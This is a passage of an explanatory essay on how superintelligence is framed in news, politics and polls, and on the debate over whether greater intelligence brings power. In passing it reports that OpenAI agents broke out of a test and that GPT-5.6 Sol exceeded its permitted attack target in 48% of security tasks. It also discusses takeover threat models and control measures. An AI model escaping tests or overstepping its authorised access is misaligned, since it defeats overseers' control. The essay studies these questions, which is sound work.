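The two probabilities are the chances that the speaker would give the warning if the danger is real and if it is not. If an executive would give the same warning in either case, the probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1, and the odds do not change. The listener should then ignore the warning. The listener would need some reason to think that executives warn more when the danger is not real before treating the warning as evidence of safety.

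A speaker's motive matters more when the listener has to take more on trust. Ball objects that nobody asked how an Anthropic researcher had arrived at a risk of extinction above 10%. Without the reasoning, a listener has to rely on the researcher's judgement and honesty, and his employer's interests are relevant to both. Carlsmith published his premises and his estimate for each step, so even a reader who suspects his motives can check the argument.

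## How companies, news media and governments frame superintelligence, and what the public believes

Most people hear executives' warnings and promises through journalists or politicians, who choose what to stress. In September 2026, for example, a researcher's complaint about two AI companies became worldwide news about human extinction, and three weeks later the US government made "Super Intelligence" its official name for all AI, including spam filters. Polls from that autumn show that the public was worried, but it is much harder to show that news stories or films caused the worry.

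### Hope and fear in the news

Researchers usually study news frames through content analysis. They collect many articles, sort them into categories by fixed rules and count the results. People once did all the sorting by hand, but software now does much of it, so samples have become larger. However, a program that rates an article as "positive" may fail to identify what the article is positive about.

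In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos examined how news outlets in 27 countries reported the harm that AI does or might do. Of their six categories of harm, risks to society in general came up most often, followed by legal risks and threats to people's rights, harmful content, effects on people's thinking, threats to humanity's existence and, last, damage to the environment. The mix varied with an outlet's political leaning. The study counted only harms, so it doesn't show what share of stories were hopeful.

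For *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), Lu Xian and colleagues collected 24,827 articles published between January 2018 and November 2023, then used one program to group them by topic and another to rate their tone. Most of the coverage was neutral to positive. Articles about business were the most favourable, and those about regulation and security ranged from neutral to negative. Tone is only a rough guide to whether an article tells a salvation or subjugation story, since a report on a company's profits and a report on a cure for ageing may both count as positive.

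British headlines from early 2023 look much darker. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins read 671 of them, published from January to May, for *What they're not telling you about ChatGPT* (2023), and the largest group warned of impending danger. ChatGPT was new, and during those months thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the strongest models. Editors write headlines to attract readers, so headlines are likely to be more alarming than the articles below them, but many people read only the headline.

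Older studies of American newspapers found more hope than fear about AI. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz paid online workers to rate paragraphs that mentioned AI in the *New York Times* from 1986 to 2016. Optimism outweighed pessimism throughout, although worries about losing control of AI grew towards the end. Ching-Hua Chuan, Wan-Hsiu Tsai and Su Jung Cho found that five American newspapers mentioned AI's benefits more often than its risks between 2009 and 2018, but described the risks more specifically.

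The best-known count of who gets quoted dates from 2018, when Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen analysed 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate*. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and plans. A third of the sources came from industry, about twice as many as from universities, and 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. This gives some support to Bender's complaint about how journalists choose their experts, but it doesn't show that they prefer frightening experts, because most of these companies were promoting something they sold.

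The typical article about AI in these samples was business news with a fairly hopeful tone. Extinction was a minor theme, though it sometimes filled the headlines for a few weeks. It did so again in the autumn of 2026, after the samples end.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from an enormous amount of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

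Coxon's argument was mainly about companies and competition. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not make such a decision alone. In this frame, the issue is who gets to decide, the companies are responsible, and the remedy is to give other people a say.

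Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI reliably pursue what people want, replied within hours that Coxon was right. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Ball wanted reporters to ask about the reasoning behind that estimate. Hubinger added that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for a superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton also endorsed the warning.

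The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that the thread had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement that he was resigning from OpenAI. The number of readers was certainly smaller, since X can count the same person more than once and many people scroll past a post without reading it. paddo also quotes Amodei, who said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and then published a plan to keep building.

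*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), published by Axios the next morning, framed the news in the most common way. The headline is fair to Hubinger, whose words it repeats almost exactly, but it leaves out Coxon's point about who should decide. It presents the issue as whether everyone will die, and people who read only the headline don't learn who is responsible or what to do. Later that day, Axios published an explainer, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), under a picture of an explosion in the shape of an AI symbol.

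Coxon contributed to this himself. In *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, he told CBS News that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *The Terminator* and other science fiction films. Anyone who remembers Skynet can follow the comparison, but the phrase "smart enough to kill us" leaves out Skynet's missiles and makes it sound as if intelligence alone would be enough to kill everyone.

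Other outlets framed the same events differently. In *Scientific American*, Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* cited people who work on computer security, who argued that the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight rather than panic. This makes the problem sound like one that institutions know how to handle. The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* used a word for Coxon that usually means someone whose predictions are exaggerated. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that by 10 September the US defence department had rejected the warning while other researchers supported it, which turned the story into a dispute between two camps.

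Two weeks later, Walker (2026) wrote in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* that one researcher had "quipped" that AI had a greater than 10% chance of destroying humanity. If she meant Hubinger, the word is wrong, because he had written that he earnestly believed it. Readers who first saw the estimate in her article would have taken it for a joke.

### How AI became "Super Intelligence"

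President Trump framed the same technology differently. Speaking to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, he complained that the word "artificial" made AI "sound fake" and announced that American documents would now call it "super intelligence". He compared warnings that AI would kill everyone to a hoax, rejected any international scheme to control it and promised to encourage it rather than rein it in. The danger he described was that China might win the race. Walker notes that the speech came amid protests over data centres, worries about jobs and alarm caused by Anthropic and OpenAI researchers.

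Trump had also asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose a name. Stanciuc reports that "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and that the order mentions no other consultation. According to Walker, "superior intelligence" had won at least one of his other polls. "Supreme" was also on offer, as Schwartz (2026) recalls in *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*

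Trump signed the order on 29 September. The White House announced it in a *Fact Sheet* (2026) titled "President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence". Federal departments now have to use the new name, or SI for short, in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt.

The order's reasons, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), are that today's strongest systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence, and that they do more than imitate human thinking or automate parts of it. The order also says they help people achieve what was previously impossible in science, medicine and nearly every other field. This resembles the salvation story, except that the era of superintelligence has supposedly already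 begun.

The reasons given concern the strongest systems, but the order's definition covers far more. It comes from an existing law, which defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. A spam filter and a program that suggests films can each do only one task, but both meet this definition and so are now officially Super Intelligence.

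The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the law. No new definition seems to have been made public by 6 December, when Giella was still using the old one to explain the term.

The document carries the signatures of Trump and six technology leaders: Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Earlier that month, Amodei had said publicly that he mostly agreed with Coxon. He could support a new name for AI and still fear what it might do, but his signature helped present the technology as a national achievement. Guy Zidkia, the head of a smaller AI company, mylo AI, told Giella that the name reflected where the industry was already heading.

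### Three meanings of one word

The name "super intelligence" was a problem because it was already a term of art, according to *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026), and no machine had reached it in Bostrom's sense. Walker could not establish whether Trump had meant to refer to this older idea.

On 23 September, between the speech and the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence, as Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that matches or exceeds human mental abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any AI system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

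A system that merely matches people would usually be called AGI, so the bill's threshold is much lower than Bostrom's. The clause about disempowerment is closer to what people fear because it is based on what a system could do to humanity, and it would cover a dangerous machine that was poor at most other tasks. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and people who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

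Trump's order would require federal officials to call even a spam filter Super Intelligence. Sanders and Casar would prohibit artificial superintelligence but not spam filters. Someone who heard only the slogans could easily think that Sanders and Casar wanted to ban all AI. Conversely, if the government announces that Super Intelligence is helping schoolchildren and scientists, people may conclude that the superintelligence they were warned about has arrived and is harmless.

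Congress and the states do not have to use the name. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from the same state, predicted that from 2027 Congress would reserve "Super Intelligence" for models at or near the level the term originally described. Trump has called people who still use "artificial intelligence" the enemy, but his own departments still use it. Giella found "AI" four times on a State Department page about its main effort on Super Intelligence. Six of the 12 projects that won the Energy Department's awards for Super Intelligence in science have "AI" in their names.

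### An official warning in China

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, took the opposite position from Trump on the danger. Its essay "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*.

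The essay presents the problem as one of international governance and proposes rules shared by several countries, which Trump had rejected at the United Nations. China's government has its own reasons to like this frame, since shared rules would give it a say in how American companies develop AI. But an official warning in a party journal counts against the view that talk of extinction is merely an American sales technique. It also weakens the argument that the United States must race because China does not take the danger seriously, though an essay is much weaker evidence than what Chinese laboratories do.

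### What people believe

*Scary Robots*, the British survey by Cave and colleagues, is a useful record of opinion before ChatGPT. A market research firm questioned 1,078 people online for the BBC and weighted the answers to match the population. About 85% had heard of AI. Asked how they would describe it to a friend, 42% of the 622 people who answered gave a plausible definition, and a quarter mentioned robots. Some just wrote "scary" or "creepy".

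All respondents who had heard of AI then read eight statements based on the hopes and fears that Cave and Dihal had found in fiction. They rated each statement on two scales from 1 to 10, one from concerned to excited and the other from unlikely to likely. The percentages below for these ratings count only the three lowest or three highest scores.

| What AI might do | Had heard this | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
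|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Transform medicine so that people could live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Be the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |
| Make people too reliant on machines and replace them | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
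| Make people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Let computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

More than twice as many people had heard that computers might become more powerful than us as had heard that AI might let us live forever, and people also found the first idea more believable. The wording explains part of the difference, because the second idea is more extreme. Living forever is about the largest promise anyone makes for AI, but computers could become "more powerful than us" without killing or ruling anybody. People would probably have found a claim that AI might kill everyone less believable than the first idea, and a claim that AI might cure some cancers more believable than the second.

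People worried most about losing jobs and human company, which could happen without superintelligence. About 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some thought the technology would advance whatever anyone did, and others said nobody would ask for their opinion. Executives who described superintelligence as inevitable were therefore speaking to people who mostly already felt unable to influence AI.

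Pollsters have asked Americans much more about AI since then. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), Our World in Data compared five surveys that asked different questions and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. This agreement is better evidence than any single poll, because one unusual question could not have produced it.

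AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed US adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The question did not mention superintelligence or extinction, so people could have answered "too fast" because of concerns about their jobs, their children's homework or a data centre near their home.

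A Quinnipiac University poll from September 2026 came closer to the subjugation story by asking Americans how concerned they were that AI could threaten human survival in the future. It found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned, which does not mean that 73% expect AI to kill us. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might reasonably be very concerned, since so much is at stake, and someone who is "somewhat" concerned may never have thought about it before the pollster called.

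The difference between this figure and the 45% in Britain who worried about more powerful computers doesn't show that fear has risen, because the two surveys asked different questions in different countries. The British figure also leaves out anyone who chose 4 out of 10, and many of those people might have called themselves somewhat concerned.

### Whether stories change minds

Even if worry did rise in September 2026, polls could not show that Coxon caused it. Better AI models had appeared that year, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test during the summer, and people were protesting against data centres. Any of these could have increased both the coverage and the worry. Worry can also increase coverage, because editors print more articles about extinction when readers want them.

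Comparing individuals has a similar problem. If people who read a lot about superintelligence are more afraid of it, reading may have frightened them, or they may read about it because they were already afraid. Age, education and politics affect both what people read and what they fear, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they measure.

An experiment avoids this by randomly assigning the stories people see. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three such experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants saw headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, some about its current harms, and others about its benefits. All then reported how worried they were about various risks.

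The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about present harms such as bias and false information. Participants in every group were much more concerned about these present harms than about catastrophe. This counts against the claim by the industry's critics that talk of extinction is a distraction, at least for readers.

The critics could reply that attention is scarcer in newspapers and parliaments, which have limited pages and limited days. Stories about extinction might therefore push stories about warehouse workers off the front page without changing what readers think of those workers. Hoes and Gilardi did not test this. They also measured only the immediate effect of a few headlines, and weeks of coverage like that of September 2026 might have a different effect.

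There is less evidence about films. In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied American attitudes to autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons, but this is only a correlation. Reminding people of the films before asking their opinion had little effect on most of them, but a stronger effect on those who had watched a lot of these films. A reference to *The Terminator* may therefore influence mainly its fans.

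A film's effect on what people believe can be hard to predict. Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned British cinema-goers before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film in which climate change freezes much of the northern hemisphere within days. Their paper, *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), found that the film made viewers more anxious about the climate but less inclined to believe that climate change would cause extreme events. Viewers had trouble telling the science from the fiction. A film about superintelligence might likewise frighten people about AI and still make a real takeover seem less plausible.

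## The argument that intelligence is not omnipotence, and the reply

The salvation and subjugation stories both depend on greater intelligence bringing greater power. The best-known criticism of that link is a five-page book review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014). Davis called the first three chapters of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best survey he had seen of the ways people might build such a machine, but he thought most of the rest depended on unsupported assumptions, including three about power. According to Davis, Bostrom assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow almost without limit, that a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power, and that enough intelligence brings virtual omnipotence.

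Rob Bensinger replied for MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. He considered Davis's review one of the more substantial criticisms of MIRI's ideas, but complained that it overstated Bostrom's claims.

### One quantity or many

Bostrom describes the intelligence explosion with a simple equation, which *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a forum post that judges the review point by point, sets out:

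rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve. Once the machine does most of this work itself, the effort rises with its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays the same, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, where *k* is a constant, and intelligence grows exponentially. If the machine also becomes easier to improve as it gets smarter, growth may be proportional to *I*² instead, and the solution reaches infinity in a finite time. In one of Bostrom's examples, this happens after 18 months. As MIRI points out, he immediately warns that the assumptions would fail as the machine approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner.

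Neither side believes in infinite intelligence. Davis says in a footnote only that intelligence, as Bostrom treats it, has no limits short of cosmological ones, such as the size of the universe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, lists "intelligence can't be infinite" among the arguments that hardly deserve an answer. He is right to dismiss it, because a machine only has to be well ahead of us, and finite intelligence is enough for that.

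Davis has a better point about *I*, the equation's term for intelligence. Engineers can measure a machine's speed and memory, but nobody knows how these relate to intelligence, and if intelligence is not a single quantity, the equation does not describe anything. MIRI replies that Bostrom meant the equation only as an illustration. It quotes his remark that if we learned that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, since it might just be a bundle of tricks for solving IQ tests.

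MIRI prefers the philosopher David Chalmers's version of Good's argument, which replaces "intelligence" with programming ability. Programming ability tends to correlate with other reasoning abilities, so unless something prevents it, those would grow as programming ability does.

This answers Davis's wording, but much of his objection remains, because the abilities now have to improve together, and MIRI lists whether they will as an open question. *Comments* predicts that the explosion will continue unless every relevant ability meets an obstacle. That would be true if one ability could substitute for another, but if the work requires all of them, a single obstacle is enough to stop it. A machine that became a thousand times better at writing code, but no better at choosing which experiments to run, would still be limited by its choice of experiments.

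Narayanan and Kapoor share Davis's doubt. Their essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argues that intelligence cannot be measured on a single scale, especially across species. The blogger Scott Alexander and his colleagues reply in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) with a joke from a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same reasoning to "prove" that no machine can ever be larger than a human. It is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, and a hot-air balloon might have negative size if we go by weight. Size is hard to define in such cases, yet everyone knows that a jumbo jet is larger than a human.

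The joke works because a jumbo jet is longer, taller and heavier than any person, just as Bostrom's superintelligence would outperform people in practically every field. The snake is harder to compare with a person, and the AI models of 2026 are more like the snake.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that the same model scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often evaluators judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's.

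| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 97.6% | 87.8% | no figure |
| Humanity's Last Exam (questions from many academic fields), with tools | 57.2% | 65.6% | 74.2% |
| Remote Labor Index | 20.8% | 17.9% | 41.3% |
| Robot control in simulation | 29.8% | 27.6% | 64.9% |

The first row comes from OpenAI and the others from Anthropic. Percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, so these figures don't show that Astra is almost five times better at mathematics than at freelance work. But both results can be compared with what people can do. Hardly anyone could solve the FrontierMath problems, whereas a working freelancer completed every project in the index. Astra is therefore far better than nearly everyone at this kind of mathematics, but falls short of an ordinary professional on about four in five freelance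 projects.

Which model leads also depends on the test. Astra beats Fable 5.1 by about ten points in mathematics but trails it by about eight on Humanity's Last Exam. If a single quantity determined both scores, the model with more of it would lead on both tests.

The same model can get very different scores on one test, depending on the software it runs in. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar environments inside the organisation's standard software, and 99.9% inside software that let it reuse its earlier reasoning. Like the prisoner who received paper and pencils, Astra became more capable without becoming more intelligent.

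Some of the evidence favours Bostrom. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 improves on its predecessor in every row, as one would expect if the tests had something in common. But the gains range from about 5 points on a test of office work to 37 in simulated robotics, and the company may have worked on everything at once. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others. MIRI mentions this common factor, but sees no obvious reason to expect an equally informative one in machines.

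A vague quantity can still be useful. MIRI imagines a Sumerian merchant who notices, soon after the invention of writing, that good ideas lead to more good ideas, and predicts that "society's knowledge level" will rise faster and faster. No such quantity exists, but he would have been largely right. But he could not have said whether medicine or shipbuilding would advance first, and for machines that kind of detail matters a great deal. A system that became superhuman at biology ten years before it was any good at military strategy would fit the salvation story much better than one that developed in the opposite order.

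### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Second, Davis disputes the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. MIRI says this assumption is again too strong, or trivial if "intelligence" just means a certain kind of power.

MIRI puts the second possibility in brackets, but it causes much of the confusion in this debate. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of fields. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realized he had basically defined intelligence as power.

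With that definition, "more intelligence brings more power" is true in the same way as "bachelors are unmarried", so we can't infer from it what a machine with high test scores could do. If intelligence instead means skill at mental tasks, such as proving theorems or understanding a difficult text, the claim could be false, so it needs evidence. Patel notes that the most powerful people are not the best at such tasks, and suspects that extreme power may correlate more closely with height than with this skill.

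An argument goes wrong when it changes the meaning of "intelligence" partway through. For example, a company announces that its model can solve nearly all of a set of very hard mathematics problems. A reader concludes that the model is more intelligent than people, and then that it will get what it wants, because intelligence is for getting what you want. The evidence was about mathematics, but this is easy to miss because the word stays the same.

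MIRI's own definition lies somewhere between the two. MIRI uses "intelligence" to mean power that doesn't depend on an agent's physical strength or the details of its surroundings. One way to make this precise is to average an agent's success over many different situations. Suppose a machine scores 10 out of 10 in an exam, 10 at a board game and 1 in a prison, while a person scores 6, 6 and 7. The machine's average is 7 and the person's is about 6.3, so the machine is more intelligent by this measure, but the person still does better in prison. The definition is not trivial, but it doesn't tell us how the machine would do in one particular situation, such as the actual world with its locks, laws and eight billion other people.

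### Elephants, chimpanzees and Einstein

Nobody has met a superintelligence, so both sides argue from animals and from unusually clever people.

Davis asked whether a supercomputer might be to us only what an elephant is to a mouse. *Comments* objects that he confuses intelligence with brain size. The objection is partly fair, since an elephant's brain weighs over three times as much as ours and elephants do not rule us. But elephants are also cleverer than mice, by most accounts, and mice live much as they would if there were no elephants. The comparison shows that one animal can be much more intelligent than another without having any control over it.

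MIRI replies that because machines have much faster signals, their lead could be far greater than any animal's lead over another, so we have no special reason to expect a gap like the one between elephants and mice. That is true, but it doesn't give us a reason to expect control either. Elephants probably lack a particular ability, perhaps the ability to build on what earlier generations learned, and they might still lack it if their existing abilities were ten times as great.

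MIRI prefers to compare humans with chimpanzees. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being magical or all-powerful, and a machine could have an advantage over humans in the same way. Of the three examples, this one best supports the subjugation story because it is a real case of a decisive advantage without omnipotence.

It shows less about how the advantage arises. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Carlsmith, credit human power to accumulated knowledge and tools, since modern humans differ little biologically from distant ancestors who had far less power. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, asks how people developed the technology, if not by being intelligent. Both points are correct, and together they suggest that intelligence was necessary for human power but far from sufficient.

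Human power over animals is also uneven. People could exterminate the remaining chimpanzees within a few years, but for centuries they have failed to rid their own cities of mice and rats, which are small, numerous and good at hiding. A decisive advantage over one species doesn't guarantee one over another, even a less intelligent one.

The third comparison is between Einstein and an average person. Bostrom, following Yudkowsky, says that the difference between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny beside the difference between a man and a mouse. Davis calls this true and important, but rejects the conclusion that AI will therefore pass quickly from average human ability to Einstein's. Scientists know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the thinking that all people share, so the step from average ability to Einstein's could be the hardest. MIRI replies that if one generation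 of random genetic mixing can produce an Einstein, engineers working deliberately should be able to achieve much more. But random mixing produced one Einstein among billions of people, and nobody could have learned from the result how to produce another.

Recent progress favours MIRI on this point, at least in mathematics. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous best figure of 240. AI went from the level of a good student to results like this in a few years.

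Einstein is a weaker example of intelligence bringing power. In 1939 he signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, but it took Roosevelt's authority as president to start a project to build them. The government eventually built the bombs, but the US Army refused to let Einstein work on the project because it did not trust his politics.

Patel argues that the connection is much stronger for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, and they helped it build an empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that IQ predicts a country's success much better than it predicts a person's income. The correlation for countries is hard to interpret, because richer countries have better food and schools, which raise test scores, but the example of Britain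 doesn't depend on it.

Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and doubts that a single AI will outthink the world. One of his readers replied that this isn't reassuring, because an AI that can copy itself and share its memories is already a group. *AI is not normal technology* adds that powerful people don't need to be brilliant because they can hire physicists, and that an AI could hire people too. It would need money and the legal means to employ someone, or a person willing to act for it.

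Comparisons among people are also limited because everyone in them has a human brain. A weak link between intelligence and power within the human range can neither rule out nor support a strong link far beyond it.

Speed might be an exception, because it is a lead that everybody can understand. Davis says that running faster only saves time, since a slower machine could do the same things if people waited. MIRI answers that saving time is what worries Bostrom, because a mind a million times faster than ours could do about a century's thinking in an hour. Davis's argument works for problems that can wait, but it fails in a contest against an opponent, such as timed chess. *Comments* imagines a company with a potion that makes its employees work ten times faster, and expects it to take over the world unless a rival gets the recipe. Similarly, a fast machine has a decisive advantage only while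 its opponents lack fast machines of their own.

### Keeping capability from becoming power

Narayanan and Kapoor want people to talk about capability and power instead of intelligence, and they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They describe the danger in two steps. AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and that power then leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, which leaves two ways to prevent the loss of control. People can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, or make sure that powerful systems do not act against human interests.

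Those who fear superintelligence mostly think it impossible to keep a highly capable system from gaining power, so they work on keeping a powerful system from acting against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend concentrating on limiting the power systems can gain, using methods from ordinary engineering and computer security. A system gets only the access it needs for its task, a circuit breaker stops it when it crosses a limit, and people monitor it and can undo its actions. Kapoor said in a Carnegie Endowment interview that even a capable system gains power in the world only through the choices of people and organisations.

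They also claim that AI will not be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who work with the help of AI. *AI is not normal technology* answers that this is true by construction, because if the team is always "human plus AI", every improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the human. It gives the example of Garry Kasparov, who lost to the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. He then promoted a form of chess in which people teamed up with computers, and argued for many years that such teams beat the best computer alone. But by about 2013, the human partner no longer added anything.

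Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this happened in chess, but attribute it to the computer's speed, which they think doesn't matter in most real work. They predicted in 2025 that AI would far surpass people at relatively few real-world mental tasks. The prediction has already held up poorly in mathematics, where people working with AI increasingly choose the problem and leave the rest to the AI.

But a human partner who adds nothing to the moves may still decide whether to play. An owner who knows nothing about engineering can close a factory, and people who can't follow an AI's proof can switch off the computer. The claim about teams is therefore much stronger as a claim about who is in charge than as one about ability, where it is weak. Staying in charge depends on whether the person can still tell when to say no, which gets harder as the work becomes harder to follow.

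The AI Futures Project's reply concentrates on ability. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that human performance in some fields, including political forecasting and persuasion, is already close to the best anyone could achieve. Alexander and his colleagues agree that such limits exist but see no reason for them to lie at the human level. They argue that each record-breaking genius eventually loses the record to another genius or to someone with better tools. They compare Narayanan and Kapoor's claim to learning that the fastest human runs at 25 miles per hour and concluding that this must also be the speed of light.

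Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that Alexander had mostly not addressed their argument. They had never said that biology fixes human ability. In their view, tools improve it, and AI is one of those tools. Their main claim is that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a better model would still need a licence to sell a drug.

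This is the most important sentence in the exchange, and the AI Futures Project's reply about ceilings on ability doesn't address it. However, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the limits "are (and should be)" external, which mixes a fact with a recommendation. People maintain these limits and can remove them, sometimes because the machine is so useful. *AI is not normal technology* mentions people who let AI answer their emails without reading them, and the Pentagon's request to use Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 also gains its power through the choices of people and institutions, as Kapoor says a machine must, and the story still ends in disaster.

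### Superintelligence without common sense

In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a different objection, using an example from Stuart Russell. A superintelligent system is told to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level, and decides to do it by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell finds this machine incoherent because it supposedly has more general wisdom and better social skills than any human, along with a computer's speed and precision, but lacks the common sense to see that nobody wanted this.

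She argues that human intelligence is an integrated whole. She thinks our emotions, desires, biases and sense of self may be what makes us generally intelligent, rather than defects that an engineer could leave out, though she admits that she can't prove it. She cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer could add fast and answered, "perhaps not". Our neurons constantly perform complex calculations, but we can't use those calculations to add up a grocery bill, and a thinking machine might have no better access to its own circuits.

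Hofstadter turned out to be half right. Like people, language models have often made mistakes in long sums that a pocket calculator would get right. But they can write and run a short program to do the sum much faster than a person could, so the limitation hardly matters in practice.

Mitchell's criticism works well against a machine that misunderstands its instructions, but the subjugation story doesn't need such a machine. In the same review, Davis made the related argument that a machine that manipulates people must understand what they consider moral, and that if it understands morality, it should be easy to make it behave morally. MIRI replied that a person can understand a stranger's motives without coming to share them. Russell's climate machine might likewise know that people would object, and not care. Mitchell would answer that values and social judgement develop along with intelligence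 in anything that grows up in human society. That is a reasonable guess, but plenty of people with excellent common sense have grown up in human society and done terrible things.

The AI models of 2026 provide a small test of whether more skilled models also show more restraint. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible computer security tasks and watched whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time. The same model had scored 83% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so its skill at mathematics did not reliably keep it within its permissions. GPT-6 Astra is better at mathematics and never overstepped. OpenAI had worked on that behaviour specifically, which suggests that developers can train restraint into a model but can't expect it to develop without that work. Mitchell could object that neither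 model is generally intelligent in her sense. The evidence is also a single evaluation by the company that sells both models.

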